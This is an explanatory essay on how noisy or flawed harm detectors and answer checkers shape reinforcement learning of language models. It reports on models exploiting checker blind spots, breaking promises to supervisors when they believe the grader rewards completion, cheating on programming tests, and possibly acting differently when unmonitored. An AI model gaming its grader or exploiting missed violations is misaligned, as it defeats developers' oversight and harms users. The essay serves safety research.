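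A bound also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, a probability of harm doesn't measure how severe the harm would be, so a policy can earn the same reward for a missed catastrophe as for a missed insult.

### Verdicts reversed at random

Reinforcement learning can keep improving past the point where best-of-n sampling levels off, because it learns from many verdicts on similar outputs. A single violation may pass by luck, but violations pass less often than harmless outputs on average, and over many updates this difference determines the direction of training.

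Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. A harmless output earns on average 1 minus the false alarm rate, and a violation earns on average the miss rate. The difference is

J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. A detector that misses 20% of violations and flags 5% of harmless outputs gives harmless outputs an average reward of 0.95 and violations 0.20, so J, the difference, is 0.75. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags violations and harmless outputs equally often.

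Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor for answer checkers. In a detector's terms, their result is

average noisy reward = J × true reward + miss rate

The last term is the same for every output, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, leaving the true reward multiplied by J. The average update then points in the same direction as with a perfect detector but is shorter. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. If half of the outputs are violations and the groups are large, the gap in average advantage between harmless outputs and violations is 2.00 with a perfect detector and 1.52 with this one.

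A developer who knows both error rates could undo the shrinkage by giving each pass a reward of (1 − 0.20)/0.75 = 1.07 and each flag a reward of −0.20/0.75 = −0.27. Harmless outputs then receive an average reward of 1, and violations receive an average of 0. The corrected reward is noisier, and the correction works only if the miss rate is the same for all violations. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels the correction unless the developer applies it after the group normalization.

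Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run. If p is the share of bad outputs, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive or zero, so bad outputs become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is zero, their share only drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays above zero, noise changes the rate of learning but not its final outcome.

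That conclusion assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β and rewards averaged over the random errors, the best policy multiplies the odds of a harmless output by exp(J/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for a perfect detector and 1,800 for one with J = 0.75. The noisy detector leaves about 12 times as many violations, and longer training can't remove them.

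### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming problems. They treated a fairly reliable set of tests as ground truth and reversed its verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

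| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. Accuracy was still improving in the settings with positive J when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

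The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, although J alone would suggest similar ones. Accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones. The theory's formulas for late training predict the reverse, because the share of wrong answers should fall with the square of time if the detector's only errors are accepting wrong programs, but only in proportion to time if it also rejects some correct ones.

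Group normalization could plausibly explain this. With groups of 8 and a starting accuracy of 12.8% on every problem, a correct program's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about 0.75 if all errors are rejections of correct programs, and by 0.60 if all are acceptances of wrong ones. Most programs are wrong at this stage, so random acceptances add more noise to each group. Late in training, most programs are correct, so random rejections do more harm.

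Safety training often resembles the late stage, because most outputs are harmless from the start. If 2% of outputs are violations and J is again 0.3, the gap in groups of 8 is about 0.79 if all errors are misses and 0.59 if all are false alarms. False alarms could therefore slow safety training more than missed violations do, as long as errors are random. The finding that wrongly accepting answers is worse than wrongly rejecting them may not carry over from answer checkers to safety detectors, at least for random errors.

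Some models tolerate much more noise than others. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward for all answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, where J is only 0.2, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

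*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a milder result for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's best validation reward was 0.658 without noise and between 0.643 and 0.678 at the noise levels tested, though each noisy setting had only one run. The study also compared two ways of adding noise, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the noise-free run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

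A likely reason is that many groups contain only correct or only wrong answers. Reversing all the verdicts in such a group still leaves every advantage at zero. Reversing one verdict in a group of 8 correct answers gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, so the update lowers the probability of a correct answer. At a noise level of 10%, at least one verdict would be reversed in 57% of such groups. A safety detector that judges each output separately would produce this second kind of noise, which reverses verdicts individually.

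Training settings also affect how much is lost. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but lacked clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the largest losses may be partly due to the training setup.

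Some models also improve when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced unstable and at best marginal gains, and reversed rewards made performance collapse rapidly, much as the sign of J predicts. Qwen models' high MATH-500 scores under heavy noise may therefore overstate how much they learned from the rewards.

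In all of these experiments the researchers added the errors themselves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used errors that occur naturally in weak programming tests, which accept too many programs but still separate right from wrong on average. J was positive, and the share of accepted errors fell in one of three model families, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The average does not show that close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that a check before training could have identified.

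An average J can hide the same kind of pattern in a safety detector. A detector that misses 20% of violations overall may miss 97% of one uncommon kind. If it flags 5% of harmless outputs, J for that kind is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, and training would favour those violations over harmless outputs.

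## Which detector errors can a policy exploit?

If a detector misses one kind of violation far more often than others, a policy may learn to produce that kind. Whether it does depends on four conditions:

1. The error favours the policy, so that a violation earns the reward meant for a harmless output.
2. The error depends on a property of the output, such as its format or style, so that another output with the same property will probably get the same wrong verdict.
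3. The policy produces outputs with this property often enough during training for the reward to reinforce them.
4. These outputs earn more reward on average than honest compliance, meaning outputs that do the task without a violation.

Random errors fail the second condition. Errors tied only to the prompt are an intermediate case. If a detector passes every answer to questions about one drug, the policy can't make users ask about that drug more often, but it can learn to answer those questions differently from other questions. Gupta and Joshi report that checker errors tied to particular inputs gradually erode accuracy or do only limited damage.

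A policy also can't learn to exploit a property that never appears in its training outputs. Lee and colleagues' training run produced 76,800 outputs. In a run of that length, a type of output with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 7% chance of appearing at least once, unless earlier updates make it more likely.

Whether a violation pays better than honest compliance depends on how often the detector misses that kind of violation and on what the violation gains. Suppose a violation brings b more task reward than an honest answer, and the developer deducts λ for every flagged output. On average, a violation loses λ × (1 − miss rate) and an honest answer loses λ × (false alarm rate), so the violation pays better if

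b > λ × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

The expression in brackets is J for that kind of violation. With a penalty of 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, a violation that adds 0.2 to the task reward earns a higher total reward than an honest answer if the detector misses more than 75% of such violations. Doubling the penalty raises that figure to 85%. But if J is negative, a larger penalty makes the violation more attractive, because honest answers are penalized more often than violations of that kind.

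### Why false alarms fade and missed violations spread

False alarms and missed violations can be equally common at the start of training, but their frequencies can then change very differently. The table shows an invented policy before and after training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. In the last column, a violation also earns 0.4 in extra task reward, as a misleading sales pitch might if it closes more deals.

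| Kind of output | Share before training | Share after, no extra reward | Share after, with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passed | 80% | 98.8% | 59.4% |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarm) | 10% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Violation, flagged | 9% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Violation, passed (missed) | 1% | 1.2% | 40.6% |

False alarms almost vanish during training, whether or not violations earn extra reward. A policy learns only from outputs it samples, and each flag makes similar outputs rarer in the next batch. The policy therefore stops producing the harmless outputs that the detector flags, even though the detector itself hasn't improved. Missed violations become more common if they earn extra reward, because each one that passes makes another more likely in the next batch. Without the extra reward, they increase only at the same rate as the harmless outputs that also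 pass.

Experiments with answer checkers confirm that a policy can learn to avoid wrongful rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic after deliberately adding errors to an exact checker. One version of the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models stopped using that format, and their final accuracy was within a point of what they reached with the original checker.

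A more extreme version of the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B learned to write answers that the language classifier no longer recognized as English. Training took longer in both cases but didn't collapse. Egashira and colleagues note that this escape works only if the checker accepts some alternative. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no useful signal there.

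A safety detector usually lets refusals pass. Suppose that on questions about medicines, 60% of a policy's outputs are helpful answers that the detector wrongly flags, 30% are helpful answers that pass, and 10% are refusals. If the flagged answers disappear and the rest stay in proportion, refusals rise to 25%. If the detector flags every helpful answer, only refusals remain and the false alarm rate falls to zero. The developer then has to look at the refusal rate to see the harm the false alarms have done.

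When violations are rare, random false alarms can do more harm than random misses. But if the errors depend on a property of the output, misses do more harm, because the policy can learn to avoid outputs that trigger false alarms and to produce mostly violations that the detector misses.

### What each error costs the developer

The reward is the policy's measure of success, but the developer also has to weigh the harm of a missed violation against the nuisance of a false alarm. Passing an output with score s costs, on average, the cost of a miss times the probability that the output is a violation. Flagging it costs the cost of a false alarm times the probability that it is harmless. The developer should flag the output if passing it would cost more. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is for a violation than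 for a harmless output:

flag if P(s | violation) / P(s | harmless) > (false alarm cost × harmless rate) / (miss cost × violation rate)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and 0.1% of outputs are violations, the right side is (1 × 0.999)/(1,000 × 0.001) = 0.999. The rarity of violations almost exactly offsets the greater harm of missing one, so the developer should flag any output whose score is at least about as likely among violations as among harmless outputs. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, the developer should flag everything above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of one half would be right only if both errors were equally bad.

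Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs are violations, and that missing one does as much harm as about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose also that detector scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless outputs and 3 for violations. The best threshold is then 1.5, and both error rates are 6.7%. The detector misses about 7 violations and raises about 6,700 false alarms, for a total harm equal to that of 13,400 false alarms. If it flagged only outputs that were more likely than not to be violations, it would raise only 7 false alarms but miss 79 violations, and the total harm would be nearly six times as great.

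The calculation uses the violation rate and the distribution of scores, and training changes both. If violations fall to 0.01% of outputs and their scores stay the same, the required likelihood ratio rises to 10 and the best threshold to 2.3. The old threshold would then be too strict.

But the scores probably won't stay the same, because training removes the violations that the detector scores highest. Suppose violations again make up 0.1% of outputs, but their mean score has dropped from 3 to 0.5. The old threshold now misses 84% of them, and the cost rises to about 91,000. The best new threshold, 0.25, lowers the cost only to about 80,000 and flags 40% of all harmless outputs, because violations now score much like everything else. A developer who relaxes the threshold because there are fewer flags may be doing so just when the remaining violations have become harder to detect.

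The same problem affects yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou and colleagues' checker passed 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions but 83% of a strong model's. If it also passed nearly all correct solutions, the weak model's correct solutions were about three times as likely to pass as its wrong ones, while the strong model's were only 1.2 times as likely. A decision rule based on the first ratio would give far too much weight to the strong model's passes.

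### Experiments with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers because they could always calculate the right answer and so measure every error the checker made. They trained with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, drawing 4 answers to each of 64 questions at every step. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% of test questions correctly and OLMo3-7B 16.2%. The table gives both models' accuracy after training.

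| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
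| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though they also lowered the final result, especially for OLMo3-7B. Accepting near misses or the opening word caused a plateau because almost every answer soon earned the full reward. Nearly all advantages were then zero, so the models had little left to learn from. The programming word caused accuracy to collapse far below its starting level.

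The two words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used each one. The opening word came before ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which was often correct. With the programming word, the models wrote code and then made up the result of running it, so rewarding that word also rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute the advantage that each answer would have had under an exact checker, and average it over the answers that contain the trigger, the property that sets off the wrong verdict. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers then chose 30 short phrases with a positive value and about as many with a negative one, and trained OLMo3-7B separately with each phrase as a trigger. They describe four of these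 runs in detail:

| Conditional advantage of the phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that went with good answers spread along with those answers and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Phrases that went with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common but faded if they were rare. The common and rare phrases that went with bad answers had almost the same conditional advantage, but in groups of 4, the rare one would appear in about 22% of groups at the start and the common one in about 42%. The rare phrase probably faded because the model learned to answer correctly before it had received enough reward for the phrase.

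Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding by saying that damage follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. This product is a useful shorthand for the two factors, but it doesn't rank the four runs by damage. It is 0.033 for the first phrase, 0.011 for the second, −0.008 for the third and −0.017 for the last. A run with a positive product had moderate damage, one with a slightly negative product had almost none, and one with a more negative product lost nearly all its accuracy.

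Another test varied how reliably a trigger worked. When the programming word earned a reward only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell at first but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but Egashira and colleagues calculate that quantity from the true reward, which doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

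The average rewards explain this better. Answers with the programming word were almost always wrong, so their average reward was about 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 in the three settings. Qwen3-1.7B could average about 0.86 by learning to do the sums, so in the long run only a trigger that always worked gave more than that.

The experiments also included triggers that the policy couldn't reach or could hardly control. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the programming word during training, and it learned about as well as with an exact checker. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range. Most ranges were hard to hit, and in most settings fewer than 30% of wrong answers passed and training only slowed down. Ranges near the length that the models' answers reached anyway were easier to exploit.

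A checker with a lower error rate at the start of training didn't always produce a better model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it covered only answers above the right value or only answers below it. The checker made fewer errors on the untrained model's answers, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

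Using an exact checker for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but it had to be used every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers planted every error, and a single rule covered every question. A real detector's errors could be harder to find or could interact with one another.

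### Errors that nobody planted

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also tested whether the natural errors of weak programming tests do similar damage. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 tasks, which came from a public set with about three tests per task. One group earned rewards for passing these original tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The design and the main comparison were fixed before training began.

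After 400 steps in the main model family, the group trained with the original tests had received 8.37 points more training reward than the other group. On new problems, scored with the larger sets of tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. Both groups had improved on their starting model, so the weak tests had inflated the training reward without measurably harming average ability.

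The policy had many chances to earn undeserved reward. A check before training had identified some tasks as leaky, and 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs.

Two of the four conditions can explain why this didn't lead to a collapse. First, when a group contained both correct and wrong programs that passed, they earned the same reward, so the wrong programs had no advantage. Second, the errors had little in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 wrong programs that the study confirmed were all different. Unlike a planted keyword, which works on every question, a wrong program that passes three particular tests usually doesn't help with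 the next task.

The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find a more general weakness. The average could also hide damage. In the main family, models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new problems whose original tests were leaky, but in another family they did better. A stable average would be less reassuring for a safety detector than for programming, because one missed violation may do serious harm even if the policy's overall behaviour is unchanged.

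### The dispute over the word "adversarial"

Writers disagree about whether exploitation of this sort counts as adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant require an agent with goals of its own, and they divide the category in two. In the first group of cases, the agent already has a different goal and acts in the knowledge that someone else will select on the measure. The second group they call cobra effects, after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Here the person in charge uses an incentive to change the agent's goal:

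agent's new goal = agent's original goal + the measure

Training with a detector penalty resembles this second group, with the task reward replacing the original goal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that adversarial failures occur through the regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms. On their account, "adversarial" describes who applies the pressure and why, rather than a fourth statistical relation between the measure and the goal.

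The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful. It also objects that Garrabrant defined regressional and extremal Goodhart by statistics but adversarial Goodhart by agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The essay later softens both points, accepting that no single formalism may cover the whole phenomenon and proposing to subdivide the adversarial category rather than drop it. It is more critical of regressional Goodhart, arguing that selecting on a noisy measure doesn't make the measure any worse. In a reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He described failures with several agents as ordinary single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

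A looser usage applies the term to any search that finds structured errors. This usage is attractive because very simple procedures can find them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, code and software commands, and searched a fixed pool of answer templates for wrong answers that the checkers accepted. The search found such an answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for software commands. Every trial succeeded within four queries.

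Ray also ran a search that kept high-scoring templates, altered them and tried again. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 15% of the answers were correct. With a strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. The search had no goals and no knowledge of how the checker worked, which shows that exploitation requires no intent. Its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would find such errors, because the pool was designed to contain many errors that the checker accepted.

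Gao and colleagues used "adversarial" in the strict sense. They expected no adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because the models weren't powerful enough to carry out such a strategy, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models that were.

### What intent adds

More recent models come closer to the strict sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. A model that pursues reward and one that pursues its developer's intent behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so measuring reward-seeking requires telling the two apart.

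Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

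The models came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also went from small to large in a second test, where the model had a temptation to falsify official reports.

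Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with harmless matters of programming style. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The tests show that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks the grader rewards, but they didn't give the models a detector with a blind spot, so they don't show whether a model looks for violations the grader would miss.

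Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which is using a particular strategy to get undeserved reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that neither implies the other. A model can repeat a trick that worked in training without any idea of a grader, as Egashira and colleagues' models did with a keyword, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward. But the two seem to be connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. In one of the style tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

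A policy with beliefs about its grader could be less dependent on finding an exploitable property by chance. Without such beliefs, a policy has to produce a missed violation and receive the reward before it can learn from it. A policy that can reason about its detector might work out from general knowledge which violations the detector is likely to miss, and produce one on the first attempt. It might also adjust at once when the developer replaces the detector, whereas a learned habit would need further training to change. It might also behave differently when it believes no detector is present, and tests with the detector switched on would not reveal this.

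GRPO gives a missed violation the same advantage whether the policy planned it or produced it by chance, and the harm to a user is the same. According to Redwood Research's account of how training selects motivations, a policy can also seek reward without a coherent long-term goal. The account describes a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern that favours actions the model believes will bring high reward.

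Reward-seeking may become more likely as training covers more kinds of task. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* found that it could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, as long as training was diverse enough. Attending to whatever the grader rewards can help a policy in every environment, while a trick that exploits one detector's errors helps only where that detector is used. But even a policy that attends closely to its grader can gain from missed violations only if the detector misses some that the policy can find and produce.

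## Why do accurate learned classifiers still have exploitable errors?

A classifier can label almost every input correctly and still mislabel inputs very close to ones it gets right. Researchers first noticed this in image classifiers. For most photographs that such a classifier labels correctly, there is another image, called an adversarial example, that looks the same to a person but gets a wrong label. These errors exist even when no attacker is looking for them.

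A classifier can have a low error rate on randomly drawn inputs even when a typical input is close to an error. Similarly, a large sheet of paper hung across a room takes up almost none of the room's volume, yet most people in the room may be standing close to it. Validation measures only the error rate. The distance from a typical input to the nearest error matters more when a policy trains against a detector, because training searches for high scores.

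### Rare errors close to almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Half of the inputs lay on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier had to tell which sphere a point came from. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, and the researchers estimated its error rate at below 1 in 10 million.

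They then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved each one in small steps that made the network's answer worse. After every step they returned the point to the sphere, so its correct label never changed. The nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The reason is a property of high-dimensional spaces known as concentration of measure. In 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Whichever direction someone chooses as the pole, nearly all points therefore lie within 0.1 of the equator. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of the cap is then only about 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is about that far from an error. A cap is also the best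 case, since any other shape with the same area brings errors closer on average. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for every possible classifier, the average distance is at most about

inverse normal(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. The inverse normal function converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 99% into 2.33. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for 1 in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

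A second experiment shows how a very accurate classifier can still have errors nearby. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. After training on a million points, 325 of the axes had the wrong length. A random point extends a little way along every axis, so the mistakes average out, and the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. A search that moves a point along one of the wrong axes finds an error because nothing cancels the mistake. With unlimited training data, the same network got every axis right and made no errors, so nearby errors are unavoidable in this experiment only if the error rate stays above zero.

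### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance to something easy to measure, the error rate on images with random noise. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and that everything beyond it is an error, so that the errors fill a half-space. The noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. Therefore

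distance to the nearest error = −σ × inverse normal(error rate in noise)

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier is wrong about 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the length of the noise is typically σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so typical noise has a length of about 39. The classifier is still correct after 99% of random changes of that size, yet a change about 170 times smaller in the right direction causes an error.

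Real boundaries are curved, but the formula matched several image classifiers fairly well. For one photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies received a particular wrong label when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. A search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula's distance for one label can be far larger than the distance to the nearest error.

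### Do real images have to behave this way?

The theorems about spheres don't apply directly to photographs. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but only for classes that spread widely over the space of possible images. If a class occupies a very small region, the result guarantees nothing. The paper concludes that the vulnerability comes more from the distribution of the data than from the number of dimensions.

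A classifier's errors can be much closer to ordinary inputs than its error rate requires. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, about a fifth of that distance.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of dimension by training classifiers on the same images at different sizes. As the width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel needed to produce an error in 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, even for the most robust classifiers. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total distance to an error grew somewhat, but it shrank relative to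 the size of the image. The researchers also estimated that each class's share of the space shrank at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, which breaks the assumptions of the theorems. High dimension seems to make errors easier to reach, but the researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of neural networks.

### Predictive but fragile features

A rival explanation is that training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including features that people can't see and that a small change to the input can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise when someone changes these fragile features but not the ones people rely on.

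Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as cat.
2. Change the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat.
3. Store it in a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on this set and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new labels are wrong. Yet the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained features that really do predict the class, because the new classifier should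 have learned nothing useful if they had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first one.

This would also explain why an image that misleads one classifier often misleads another. Classifiers trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also misled most often by image changes made to mislead the original classifier.

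Not all errors fit this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared each attacked classifier with four copies that differed only in their random starting point. If an altered image also misleads the copies, it probably uses features of the data. If it doesn't, the researchers attribute the error to a bug, meaning a flaw specific to one set of weights. Many of the smallest successful changes exploited bugs, while most larger ones exploited features. Slight random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of images made to mislead only one classifier, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues regard the two types as ends of a spectrum.

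For a harm detector, these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where missed violations lie | Would a second detector trained on the same data miss them? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Close to most outputs | Not necessarily | A very large reduction in the error rate |
| Fragile features | Wherever a feature that usually goes with harmless outputs appears in a violation | Usually | Training data in which the feature doesn't predict the label |
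| Bugs | In irregular places that depend on the training run | Rarely | Several separately trained detectors |

### Shortcuts in harm detectors

The geometric explanation is hard to apply to text because text differs from images. A writer can't change a word by a tiny amount, and replacing a single word can turn a harmful instruction into a harmless one. A policy also chooses among fluent answers that may differ in every word, rather than looking for the smallest change to a given text. The errors most relevant to it are therefore likely to come from broad properties such as tone or format. A detector that relies on such a property instead of the harm itself has learned a shortcut.

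*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how ordinary training produces shortcuts. If a superficial feature predicts the label in most examples, the classifier soon uses it to get those examples right with high confidence. Those examples then contribute little to further learning. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%, the gradient on that label's logit is only a fiftieth as large as at 50%. Little training signal remains for learning the real feature, and the classifier may memorize the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

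In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one shortcut to a likely source in the training data. Developers often have a safety-trained model write the harmless answers to harmful prompts and an unrestricted model write the harmful ones, so an answer's style can predict its label. In one widely used dataset, half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts shared a stock style, and all of these were labeled "harmless".

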